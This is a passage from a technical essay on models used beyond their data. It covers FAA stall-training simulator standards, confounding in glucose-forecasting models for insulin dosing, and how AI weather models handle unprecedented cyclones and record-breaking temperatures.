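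The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, attributed the Colgan crash to the pilot's inappropriate response to the stall warning and did not blame a simulator model. But in recommendation A-10-24, as Cunningham and colleagues recount, it asked the FAA to define how faithful simulators must be to train pilots to recover from full stalls. In a companion recommendation, A-10-22, which Thomasnet reprinted, it asked for training in stalls that are both fully developed and unexpected. The FAA later concluded that poor simulator fidelity, or simulators' inability to support some kinds of training, may have contributed to several accidents, including this one.

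In August 2010, Congress made stall-recovery training compulsory for airline pilots through Public Law 111-216. The FAA's 2013 training rule moved this training into simulators and gave airlines until March 2019 to comply. At the time, the FAA's simulator tests mainly checked the speed at which an aircraft stalled and included little on how it handled afterwards. Without new standards, airlines would have had to teach recovery with models that nobody had evaluated for that purpose.

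### What the FAA requires beyond the stall

The 2016 rule requires the aerodynamic model to extend at least 10 degrees beyond the stall angle. The FAA did not want the model to end abruptly when a trainee overshoots. CAE, a simulator manufacturer, objected that a trainee who recovers properly reduces the angle at once, and asked for exceptions. The FAA refused, noting that the airline industry had recommended the same range since 1986.

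Whether 10 degrees is enough depends on which angle counts as the stall. The FAA identifies the stall by any of four cues: the nose rises no further with the column held fully back, the nose drops and the pilot cannot readily stop it, buffet becomes strong enough to deter the pilot from pulling further, or the stick pusher activates. On the Colgan aircraft, the pusher's angle was 17.5 degrees, which gives a limit of 27.5 degrees, just above the peak of 27. The NTSB counted from the aerodynamic stall at 14 degrees, which puts the peak 13 degrees beyond the stall. The FAA acknowledged that a pilot who repeatedly fights the pusher might exceed the range, but expected an instructor to stop the exercise before then.

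Up to the stall, the simulator must reproduce the warning signs of the particular aircraft type, and its operator must check it against flight data. Beyond the stall, the model only has to be "sufficiently exemplar" of the aircraft for pilots to learn to enter and recover from a stall. This standard sets no numerical limit on the model's error in the extrapolated region.

Simulator operators must state where the model is fit for use. The FAA's *FSTD Evaluation and Qualification for Full Stall Training Tasks* (2018), a guide to the rule, asks them to plot the valid range of angle of attack against sideslip, at least once for flaps up and once for flaps down. They must also list the manoeuvres used to define the model beyond the stall warning, identify the sources of its data and disclose known gaps. If a model lacks data for one way of entering a stall, the FAA can restrict the simulator to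 other ways of entering one.

This helps only if instructors know the limits. The FAA found that most simulator operators had never received those limits from the companies that supplied the models. It now requires operators to obtain them and give instructors live feedback on the simulator's expected fidelity. But the declared range has no calculated error bound, unlike the trusted domains that some robot planners compute.

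Where flight data do not exist, the FAA accepts models built from wind-tunnel tests, aerodynamic calculations and engineering judgement, including models from companies other than the aircraft's manufacturer. Results from an engineering simulator can replace flight tests that would be too dangerous. A pilot who has stalled the same type of aircraft, or a closely related one, must judge whether the simulation is realistic. If no such pilot is available, the operator can propose another method. For older simulators, the pilot's judgement can replace numerical tests of turning stalls and stalls at cruising altitude.

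Operators can also decline to qualify a simulator for full stalls, in which case they may use it only for training up to the first signs of a stall.

### An experiment with four stall models

The FAA had evidence that a model without flight data might be good enough. In 2014, Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, compared four models in a Boeing 737-800 simulator:

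- The unmodified model came with the simulator. It was almost perfectly symmetrical, so in a wings-level stall it moved mainly in pitch.
- The unmodified model with roll added random rolling near the stall.
- The representative model combined aerodynamic calculations, wind-tunnel data from similar aircraft and advice from a test pilot, but used no flight data for the stall.
- The specific model used Boeing's data from hundreds of full stalls. It served as the standard of truth for the others.

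Nine test pilots flew all four models. Eight of them had stalled a 737 or its naval version, and the ninth had stalled an older Boeing. They rated 13 statements about each model, and only one, about the amount of roll, showed a statistically significant difference between the models. The ratings varied more between pilots than between models. One pilot said the aircraft rolled no more than 10 to 15 degrees in a stall, while another recalled up to 90 degrees at high altitude. In some ratings, pilots even reported strong roll in the unmodified model, which had none of its own. If experts disagree this much, approval by one experienced pilot is weak evidence that a model is accurate.

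The researchers then divided 45 airline pilots into three groups of 15 and assigned each group one model. They did not use the unmodified model with added roll. They explained the recovery procedure to the pilots but did not tell them that the first flight would include a stall. As the pilots approached Washington's Reagan National Airport on autopilot, a 74-knot tailwind built up within five seconds and stalled the aircraft.

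All 45 pilots recovered, but only 10 followed the procedure correctly, and 19 kept pushing the nose down until the warning stopped. One pilot repeated "get the nose down" aloud without doing it. The choice of model had no detectable effect on how many pilots followed the procedure, but it did affect how far the aircraft rolled and how much height it lost. Pilots lost about 600 feet on average with the unmodified and representative models and more with the specific model, where one pilot lost nearly 1,700 feet. Training had not yet begun, so these differences show how hard each model was to fly.

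Each group then practised stalls with its own model until its pilots were proficient, and everyone took a final check on the specific model. For low-altitude stalls, the average recovery time differed by 2.8 seconds between the groups trained on the representative and specific models. At high altitude, Schroeder and colleagues detected no difference in recovery time. They also found no difference at either altitude in instructors' ratings or in the number of secondary stalls, in which the aircraft stalls again during recovery. On average, pilots performed well whichever model they had trained on.

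This gives limited support for using models built without flight data. With 15 pilots in each group, the experiment could have missed real differences. The final check repeated manoeuvres the pilots had just practised, so it did not test whether they would handle a later surprise better. The unmodified 737 model already included some loss of control near the stall, which other simulators might lack. Schroeder and colleagues concluded that the representative approach appeared feasible, but airlines might prefer flight data where they had them.

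### Could a simulator teach the wrong response?

Trainers use the term "negative training" when a simulator teaches a response that is wrong in the aircraft. Foster and colleagues had warned of this risk when simulators operate outside the range of valid data, and ICATEE considered generic stall models especially prone to it. During the rulemaking, the aircraft manufacturer Dassault objected that extrapolated behaviour might differ greatly from the aircraft's and should not count as representative. FlightSafety, a training company, asked who would be liable if a model built on engineering judgement proved inadequate.

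The FAA replied that pilots do not need to learn the exact motion, because stalls vary even in the same aircraft. Whether the aircraft rolls 10 degrees left or 20 degrees right, the pilot should reduce the angle of attack before dealing with the roll. A simulator therefore needs to show that the aircraft may roll, but does not need to predict the exact angle. The FAA added that engineering judgement had worked well in other parts of simulator models, and said it had no authority to release anyone from liability.

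The argument resembles robust control, in which one controller has to work for every system in a set. It is convincing for the direction and size of a roll, because the correct first action is the same in each case, but less so for errors in pitch. If the simulated elevator is too powerful, a trainee may respond correctly but learn to expect a quicker recovery than the real aircraft is capable of.

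How much a gap matters also depends on which term it affects. Cunningham and colleagues simulated an airliner with its horizontal tail on top of the fin. With the stick pusher off and the elevator fixed, the angle of attack jumped from 15 to 30 degrees in about three seconds. They tried three versions of pitch damping, including the old practice of holding the last value before the stall warning, and the results were nearly identical. In this manoeuvre, the damping was small beside the moments that depended on the angle of attack. Leaving out the roll asymmetry had a larger effect. Without it, the simulation could not reproduce the oscillating bank angle recorded in a real incident. (The match is not an independent test, because the researchers had tuned the elevator response and the timing of an engine failure to fit the recording.)

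The Hawker crashes suggest another limit, which is that a model accurate for an aircraft type could still be wrong for a particular aircraft. The wings of these jets are sensitive to small defects that maintenance can introduce, according to NTSB findings summarised by NBAA. An affected aircraft may stall before any warning and roll through 360 degrees several times.

### Rules and oversight up to 2026

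Researchers had not settled how much detail a stall model needs when the training deadline passed in 2019. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Safety Enhancement Concept SE 209.4* (2021), a research proposal from an industry-government partnership, called for studies of how different levels of modelling affect recovery training. The regulations still allow predicted and engineering-simulator data if the FAA finds them acceptable, according to a copy that CustomsMobile checked in February 2026. The FAA can also demand more data, including flight tests.

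*Flight Simulators* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, counts 1,181 simulators of all kinds in the FAA's simulator programme at the end of 2025, up from 190 in 1990. The programme had 25 staff, two more than in 1990, and lacked some of the skills needed to develop standards. Since 2019 it has lengthened the interval between inspections from 12 months to as much as 36 for simulators with good records. One operator asked for its simulators to be inspected more often again, but officials told the GAO that they would not consider such requests. More frequent inspections could catch a simulator that had drifted from its approved behaviour, but could not supply missing data on how the aircraft stalls.

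## Insulin dosing: accurate forecasts, wrong response to the drug

A glucose sensor that takes a reading every five minutes gives a person with type 1 diabetes 288 readings a day, so glucose data are far more plentiful than data on airliner stalls. But on nearly all recorded days, the patient or an automatic pump chose the insulin dose in response to food and blood sugar. A model fitted to such records can forecast similar days well and still mispredict how insulin affects blood sugar.

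In type 1 diabetes, the body no longer makes the insulin it needs to lower blood glucose, so patients must take it. Basal insulin is the steady background supply, and a bolus is a single dose taken with a meal or to correct a high reading. Patients usually aim to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Long periods above this range damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Glucose below it, called hypoglycaemia, can cause confusion, seizures, coma or death within hours. *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* (Bequette, Cameron and colleagues, 2016) points out that a pump can stop delivering insulin but cannot take back what it has delivered. Even rapid-acting insulin takes about 75 minutes to reach its peak effect.

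A typical model forecasts glucose 30 minutes to two hours ahead from past glucose, meals and insulin. *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes* (Khadem, Nemat and colleagues, 2026) reviews these models and their uses, which include alarms, dosing advice and pumps that adjust insulin automatically. Khadem, Nemat and colleagues write that any improvement in prediction could improve diabetes management. Whether better prediction improves dosing depends on what the model predicts.

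A forecast estimates where glucose will go if the patient doses as usual. Advice requires an estimate of where it would go under a dose that the patient would not otherwise have taken. Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Lee and Shakeri (2026), in *Interventional Flow Matching*, write this second quantity as

p(future glucose | history, do(insulin and meals = plan))

The "do" means that somebody imposes the plan, so the dose no longer carries information about why the patient chose it.

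### How a meal can reverse the apparent effect of insulin

Suppose each gram of carbohydrate raises a patient's glucose by 4 mg/dL, each unit of insulin lowers it by 30, and the patient always takes one unit per 10 grams. With c grams and u units, the change in glucose is 4c − 30u. Since c = 10u, this equals

40u − 30u = 10u

A fit on insulin alone therefore estimates that each unit raises glucose by 10 mg/dL, and it forecasts every meal perfectly. Statisticians call this confounding, because the meal affects both the dose and the glucose, and the fit attributes the meal's effect to the dose. Suppose the patient has a glucose of 100 mg/dL, is not eating, and wants to reach 120. The model recommends two units, which would actually lower the patient's glucose to 40 mg/dL, a dangerously low level.

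Adding carbohydrates to the inputs does not help if the patient never departs from the dosing rule. Effects of 4 per gram of carbohydrate and −30 per unit of insulin fit the records exactly, but so do effects of 1 per gram and 0 per unit, or 0 per gram and 10 per unit. The operator who always applied u = −0.7x created the same problem. More meals dosed by the same rule would not expose the error, even if they were held out from training.

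Real patients follow the dosing rule less consistently, so a fit on both insulin and meals can separate their effects if meals are recorded accurately. Suppose meals vary with a standard deviation of 30 grams, and doses vary randomly around the rule with a standard deviation of one unit. Without accurate meal records, a fit on insulin alone still gives +6 mg/dL per unit, wrongly implying that insulin raises glucose. The sign becomes correct only when the random variation in dose exceeds about 1.7 units. Meal records are often incomplete. One of the 12 patients in OhioT1DM, a widely used dataset, logged only 31 of at least 141 meals.

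### Two networks with almost the same accuracy

That count comes from *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* (2023), in which Prendin, Pavan and colleagues showed the problem with a real patient's data. They trained two neural networks on six weeks of data from the OhioT1DM patient with the most complete records. One network received glucose, insulin and carbohydrates directly. For the other, fixed filters first converted insulin and carbohydrates into estimates of how much of each was still active in the body. Because food and insulin act at different speeds, the filtered inputs are not proportional to each other even when the doses are proportional to the meals.

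On the last ten days of data, the root-mean-square error 30 minutes ahead was 21.4 mg/dL for the plain network and 21.7 for the filtered one. At 60 minutes, the errors were 33.2 and 33.5. An engineer choosing by accuracy would have slightly preferred the plain network.

The researchers then used SHAP, a method based on game theory that divides each prediction among the model's inputs. An input's share is the weighted average change in the prediction when that input becomes known, taken over every combination of the other inputs. In a linear model, this share is the input's coefficient times the input's distance from its average. SHAP describes what the model has learned, which may not be true of the patient. For the insulin-only model in the example above, it would assign +20 mg/dL to a dose two units above average, although the true effect of those two units is −60 mg/dL.

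In the plain network, SHAP showed that larger insulin doses tended to raise predicted glucose. In the filtered network, they mainly lowered it.

Prendin and colleagues connected each network to a simple dosing adviser. From two hours after a meal, whenever glucose was above 180 mg/dL, it searched for the dose i that minimised

(predicted glucose − 120)² + 10i²

The results are estimates from a physiological model fitted to each of five eight-hour periods after meals and rerun with the recommended doses. The plain network never recommended insulin, so median time in the target range stayed at 60.9%. With the filtered network, it rose to about 80%, and median time below range remained zero.

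The plain network's error did no more than leave glucose high, because the adviser could act only on high readings. An adviser that could also raise glucose might have recommended insulin when the patient needed food. One patient and five meals provide very little evidence of how often such errors happen.

### Changing the insulin and keeping everything else the same

Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, tested more models with the UVA/Padova simulator, which calculates the glucose of virtual patients from physiological equations. They trained the models on episodes in which an automatic controller chose the insulin doses. For 20 virtual patients left out of training, they reran episodes with different doses but the same history and meals. The difference in glucose between two such runs is the true effect of changing the insulin, at least in the simulator.

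| | Basal insulin | Bolus insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose change per unit in ordinary episodes (mg/dL) | +65.5 | +7.5 |
| Glucose change per unit when only insulin changes (mg/dL) | −11.5 | −3.3 |
| Cases in which models predicted the right direction | 5–10% | 48–86% |

The last row covers the six models that responded to insulin at all. Five were neural networks. The sixth, a classical linear time-series model, did worst on basal insulin, so the problem is not specific to deep learning. Namazi and Shakeri suggest that basal predictions were worse because the misleading association was much larger, but they have not shown this.

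Predicting the right direction was not enough to choose a good dose. The linear model was right about the direction of bolus effects most often, at 86%, but it picked the best of 14 bolus plans in only 6% of episodes. The best model managed 31%, and making the same choice every time, selected with hindsight, managed 47.5%. (The score covered only four hours and ignored insulin still active at the end, so it may have favoured large doses.)

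They also tested hypoglycaemia warnings on real patients from four clinical trials. With alarm thresholds set for about two false alarms a day, the models gave at least 15 minutes' warning of 50% of episodes that began within half an hour after a bolus, compared with 68% of other episodes. The forecasts were therefore less reliable soon after a dose, though confounding may not be the reason.

A model can also fail by ignoring insulin. It may still forecast well, because glucose changes slowly enough that its recent history predicts much of the near future. *The Driver-Blindness Phenomenon* (2025) describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues in which many flexible models forecast accurately but ranked treatments no better than chance.

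### Training a model to respond in the right direction

One remedy is to use the known fact that insulin lowers glucose when training the network. Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, trained separate networks for 13 patients from a Manchester study and the 12 in OhioT1DM. During training, they increased the estimate of active insulin by half and penalised the network if its predicted glucose rose. Some versions also used masking, which hides random glucose readings so that the network cannot rely on them alone. They then added between 2 and 15 units to the active insulin and measured how the predicted change in glucose over two hours varied with the dose.

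| Training | Manchester (mg/dL per unit) | OhioT1DM (mg/dL per unit) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty or masking | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Masking only | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Masking and penalty | −5.2 | −3.4 |
| Penalty only | −7.1 | −7.3 |

All four versions received estimates of active insulin and carbohydrates, much like Prendin's filtered network. Without the penalty, these inputs did not reliably give the response the correct sign. Even in the first row, where the average response is negative, the sign was wrong for three patients in each group.

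The version with neither penalty nor masking had the smallest error five minutes ahead. At two hours, every network was less accurate than repeating the last reading, which had errors of 58.9 mg/dL in Manchester and 58.4 mg/dL in OhioT1DM. That forecast can't respond to insulin, so choosing by accuracy would have selected a model that is useless for dosing. Ibrahim and colleagues limit this finding to rollouts of networks trained to predict one step ahead.

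The penalty corrects the sign of the response but does not constrain its size, and a model that is completely insensitive to insulin incurs no penalty. The Manchester patients' treatment settings were based on a unit of insulin lowering glucose by 32 mg/dL on average, compared with about 5 mg/dL in the networks trained with masking and the penalty. The figures are not directly comparable, because insulin continues to act after two hours. But a dosing rule that used 5 when the true value was 32 would recommend about six times the insulin needed, which is more dangerous than recommending none.

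Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues constrain the size of the response as well. Their model generates a forecast by moving a random number towards a glucose value at a learned velocity. Training penalises the model unless the velocity's sensitivity to insulin lies within a negative range and its sensitivity to carbohydrates within a positive one, both of which exclude zero. With this penalty, the two-hour forecast error on virtual patients rose from 18.3 to 24.9 mg/dL. A score for the direction of the response improved from 0.48 to 0.94, and one for ranking doses improved from almost zero to 0.92. These scores measure much the same property that the penalty encourages, so they are weak evidence that the response is the right size for a real patient. The researchers call the penalty "a structural prior, not a causal identification guarantee". It applies at points sampled in training and does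 not guarantee that every rollout stays within the ranges. The ranges are also the same for every patient.

A range can still support cautious advice if it contains the patient's true sensitivity. The Manchester treatment settings run from 14 to 73 mg/dL per unit. If we know only that a patient's sensitivity lies in this range, the largest dose that cannot lower their glucose from 220 to below 70 mg/dL is 150/73, or about two units, assuming nothing else changes their glucose. If their true sensitivity is 14, that dose lowers their glucose by only about 29 mg/dL. As in robust control, a dose chosen to be safe for every possible patient has a weak effect on many of them.

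### Dosing policies learned from records

Offline reinforcement learning learns a dosing rule, or policy, directly from existing records, without forecasting glucose separately or trying doses on patients. The records have the same confounding, and the policy may choose doses that rarely appear in them. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) describes a method that restricts doses to a safe strategy and lets patients mark the outcomes they prefer. In simulation, it reduced a measure of glucose risk by 15% compared with a commercial benchmark.

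In *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation*, Deng, Arao and colleagues (2026) trained insulin-dosing policies on the records of six OhioT1DM patients. Their algorithms discourage doses unlike those in the data, but the researchers also doubled the maximum infusion rate because they expected more insulin to help patients whose glucose was often high. The policies improved time in range for all six patients in tests on physiological models fitted to the same records.

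These models have the correct sign for insulin's effect built into their equations, which is an advantage over an unconstrained network. But they also have 12 parameters that can change over time, each between 0.2 and 1.8 times a reference value. With this much freedom, a close match to recorded glucose is weak evidence that a model has learned how strongly insulin lowers glucose, which it needs to predict the benefit of a larger dose. Hypoglycaemia, the most urgent danger, was rare in the records and occurred mainly in one patient, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the models predict it.

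Data preparation can also cause errors. Deng and colleagues condensed the records into hourly values. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that policies learned from resampled records performed worse when they controlled virtual patients in the UVA/Padova simulator.

Hospital records allow larger studies. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (2025) trained a dosing policy on records from 5,228 patients and estimated that it would score higher than clinicians on a reward measuring the quality of glucose control. This estimate depends on inferring the results of doses that clinicians did not give. It can be wrong if something missing from the records influenced both the clinicians' choice of dose and the outcome.

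### Measuring the effect of a dose

The direct way to remove confounding is to vary the dose for reasons unrelated to the patient's condition. In the meal example, suppose the patient tosses a coin before each meal to decide whether to take half a unit more or half a unit less than usual. After 100 meals, comparing the higher-dose and lower-dose groups would give an effect of −30 mg/dL per unit with a standard error of about 6. This would work even if nobody had recorded the meals, because the coin toss is unrelated to them. Exercise, stress and sensor noise would make the real error larger, and the result would apply only near the patient's usual doses.

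Even small dose changes of this kind carry some risk. *Glucose-insulin mathematical model for the combined effect of medications and life style* (2020), a study of type 2 diabetes, notes that it is hard to vary patients' doses without affecting their comfort and health. *Comparison of several data-driven nonlinear system identification methods* (2018) varied insulin in simulation, with no meals and a signal that combined many frequencies at 12 basal levels.

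Bequette and colleagues describe a safer experiment, in which clinicians inject insulin and infuse glucose into a vein at whatever rate keeps the patient's blood glucose constant. The infusion rate then shows how strongly the insulin acts over time. But responses vary so much between people, and within the same person, that researchers usually average the results over ten or more subjects, which makes the results an unsafe basis for choosing an individual's dose.

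Simulator tests are cheap and can include dangerous doses, so they are good for rejecting models that respond wrongly. Passing them is weaker evidence that a model responds correctly. US regulators accept the UVA/Padova simulator as a substitute for animal studies before human trials, but Bequette and colleagues found it of little use for fine-tuning their controller. The simulator was approved only at the population level, and they were most interested in the extreme patients for whom the controller failed. They consider closed-loop trials in people essential. In one of their hotel trials, a patient exercised at 3 p.m. on two consecutive days with a similar amount of insulin still active. On the first day, the patient's glucose fell so low that the patient needed extra carbohydrates, while on the second the exercise had almost no effect.

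## Weather models and storms or heat they have never seen

Weather models have to learn from the weather that happened to occur, because researchers can't create a stronger hurricane to collect data on it. The most destructive storms and heatwaves are also the rarest in the record. Researchers can still leave some events out of the training data and test whether the model can forecast them.

### How a model learns from past weather

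Traditional forecasts come from programs that solve physical equations for the motion, heat and moisture of the air. An AI weather model learns from examples how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. The examples usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produced by combining observations with a physics-based model.

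FourCastNet, the AI model that Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, describes the atmosphere with 20 variables at about a million points on a quarter-degree grid. It is a dynamics model without an input, because nobody controls the weather:

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t))

Training adjusts the neural network M to reduce its average error on about 54,000 six-hourly snapshots from 1979 to 2015. A five-day forecast is a rollout of 20 steps. Another model, Pangu-Weather, limits the accumulation of errors by combining networks with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, so a long forecast needs fewer steps. FuXi limits it by using separate networks for days 0 to 5, 5 to 10 and 10 to 15.

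AI models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the best physics-based ones, so they need little computing time to produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different states and show a range of possible outcomes.

It is more useful to test whether a weather model can forecast a kind of event that its training data lack than whether it can forecast a new state. Sun and colleagues call such events "gray swans" if they are physically possible but have never appeared in the record. Every forecast is in a sense out of distribution, because a state contains so many numbers, about 20 million in FourCastNet, that the weather never repeats exactly.

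### Hiding the strongest storms

A tropical cyclone is stronger when the air pressure at its centre is lower. In ERA5, a pressure of 988 hectopascals (hPa) corresponds roughly to Category 3 on the five-step hurricane scale. Sun and colleagues used this threshold to make five training sets:

| Training set | Snapshots left out |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| No strong storms | All with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, a quarter of the total |
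| Random | The same number, chosen at random from those without strong storms |
| No strong West Pacific storms | Those with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical West Pacific |
| No strong North Atlantic storms | Those with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

The random set is a control for the amount of training data. If the model without strong storms did badly only because it had less data, the model trained on the random set should do equally badly. The researchers trained five networks on each set, starting from different random weights. They tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, a threshold they treat as Category 5. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

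One of the storms was 2023's Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. Nearly all 255 forecasts from the full and random models reached Category 5, though about a day late. When strong storms were left out of training, every forecast had Lee weakening at first and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days, compared with a minimum of about 960 hPa in ERA5.

The other storms followed the same pattern. When the forecast began a day before the storm passed 988 hPa, the model trained without strong storms had some skill for the first day. Then the predicted intensification slowed sharply, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecast began a day after the storm passed 988 hPa, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the rollout had become unstable and was about to break down.

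Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. The full, random and no-strong-storms models had similar accuracy for global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 storms, and the no-strong-storms model predicted the tracks of Category 5 storms about as well as the full one. Comparing the networks in the ensemble would not have revealed the problem either, because all five agreed on a badly wrong forecast for Lee. Engineers sometimes treat disagreement between networks as a sign of danger because neural networks often disagree outside their training data, as the ten networks trained on noise-free data did.

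### Why other low-pressure storms did not help

The training set without strong tropical storms still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but they did not help because they work differently. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from condensing water vapour, and its strongest winds circle close to the centre. Storms at higher latitudes get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, and their pressure can be very low even where the wind is weak. The training data therefore included the pressures of a Category 5 storm, but not together with its winds and other conditions.

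Another possible explanation is that the model had failed to learn the physics of cyclones. Above the lowest layer of air, the forces in a tropical cyclone approximately balance:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the speed of the circling wind, g is gravity and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push from pressure, and the right side is the outward push from the circular motion and the Earth's rotation. ERA5 storms satisfy this equation. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, forecasts from the full model and the model trained without strong storms violated it to a similar extent. The full model could still forecast Category 5 storms, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the missing examples were the main cause of the other model's failure.

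The models did better when the training data lacked strong storms from only one ocean. The model trained without strong West Pacific storms predicted that all 13 Category 5 storms there would intensify, and it forecast three of them about as well as the full model did. The model trained without strong North Atlantic storms also forecast Category 5 storms there much better than the model trained without strong storms from any ocean.

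Both were still less accurate than the full model. Sun and colleagues suggest this may be because both had fewer strong storms to learn from. That explanation is plausible for the West Pacific, which accounted for about half of the strong-storm snapshots, but less convincing for the North Atlantic, which accounted for only about 9%, so differences between the oceans may matter too. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues report in SIAM News that other AI models show similar transfer between regions for extreme rainfall.

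The experiment left a wide gap between the strongest storms in training and those in the test. Real forecasting models are trained on Category 5 storms, and the next unprecedented storm may be only slightly stronger. The model trained without strong storms went about 8 hPa beyond its training limit, so it may be able to extrapolate slightly beyond its training data. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to fail similarly because they learn in the same way, but they tested only FourCastNet. Even that required training 25 networks, each for a week on four processors.

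Giving rare storms more weight in training can't help if the data contain none. Sun and colleagues think adding strong storms simulated by physics-based models is more promising. Any error in the simulated storms could then carry over into the forecasts, as it could when engineers borrow data from a similar system.

### Do AI models underestimate records?

Retraining a model without some of its data takes a lot of compute, so other researchers have tested existing models on events that broke historical records. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (April 2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. For every land grid cell outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they used the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from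 1979 to 2017 as the records. Conditions in 2020 broke the heat record in 162,751 cases, the cold record in 32,991 and the wind record in 53,345.

Over all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models predicted wind better. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in short-range forecasts. The AI models also predicted too few records and tended to miss the same ones.

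The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues write that the forecasts behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data. The researchers call this strong evidence of a "structural extrapolation problem" and expect probabilistic AI models to have it too, because they learn from the same data.

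### What an average forecast leaves out

The three AI models in this comparison each give a single forecast. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, and this average can be below a record even when the model has everything it needs to forecast one.

Suppose the best possible forecast for tomorrow's temperature is a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 40°C. The record is one standard deviation above the mean, so it has a 16% chance of being broken. A model that reports only the mean gives 38°C on every such day, so it never predicts a record, although about 16% of these days will set one.

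Choosing the days afterwards also makes this ideal forecast look worse as the record margin grows:

| Days included | Average temperature (°C) | Mean forecast (°C) | Average shortfall (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38.0 | 38 | 0 |
| Above 40°C | 41.1 | 38 | 3.1 |
| Above 42°C | 42.7 | 38 | 4.7 |
| Above 44°C | 44.6 | 38 | 6.6 |

The shortfall grows almost in proportion to the margin, even though the forecast has no cap or other fault. In reality the effect is weaker, because hotter days also tend to have hotter forecasts. If the mean forecast varied from day to day with a standard deviation of 4°C, the shortfall would grow by only 0.2°C for each additional degree. Growing errors are therefore evidence of a cap only if they grow faster than the errors of a perfect mean forecast would.

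Two studies from October 2026 make this objection. One of them, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), adds that comparing HRES with an average is unfair because HRES simulates one possible future. This difference explains why HRES predicts more records, but not why its errors on them are smaller. In the example, a future drawn at random from the correct distribution also averages 38°C on days that exceed 40°C. Its root-mean-square error on those days is 3.8°C, compared with 3.2°C for the mean. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage.

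The choice of reference data may explain part of HRES's advantage. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues measured the AI models' errors against ERA5 but measured those of HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, its estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. This is common practice because it compares each model with the kind of data it was built around. But they selected the events from ERA5, and the operational analysis showed slightly less extreme heat and cold during those events, so a forecast that tends to underestimate extremes would tend to have smaller errors when measured against it.

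The other October study, *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), repeated the 2020 comparison with the same reference for every model. Two days ahead, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES on temperature records when forecasts were compared with ERA5, but larger errors when they were compared with the operational analysis. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors against both references. The evidence that AI models predict records less accurately than HRES is therefore much stronger for wind than for temperature.

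Recalibration offers another way to compare single forecasts. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) converted each model's forecasts into probabilities using the same statistical method, which requires only that a higher forecast never makes high values less likely. After this conversion, GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than HRES about extremes in most settings, including at record thresholds. A forecast of 38°C can be useful for predicting a record if temperatures above 40°C often follow it. The study fitted and tested the probabilities on the same year, so a forecaster could not count on the full benefit in advance.

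### Testing probabilistic models on records

Probabilistic AI models produce an ensemble directly, and the share of its members above a record gives the forecast probability of breaking it. These probabilities can be scored with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better. In the example, always forecasting the correct probability of 16% scores about 0.134, and always forecasting zero scores 0.159. The first score is 16% lower, even though that forecast never rates a record as likely. The score covers all days, so it also penalises false alarms.

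Wessel and colleagues tested GenCast and WeatherNext 2, two probabilistic models from Google DeepMind, on land temperatures in 2022. They compared the two models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, both as issued and after a standard statistical correction fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. They defined a record as any temperature above the ERA5 maximum from 1979 to 2017 for that place, month and hour, and they checked the forecasts against the operational analysis.

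| | Physics-based ensemble | Corrected ensemble | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every ensemble member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Actual records divided by expected number, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than every member of the physics-based ensemble had predicted 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial chance of such heat. Across all records, the simple correction removed most of the physics-based ensemble's complete misses. So the ensemble's main fault was probably that its range of temperatures was too narrow on the warm side, which is easier to fix than an inability to simulate unprecedented heat.

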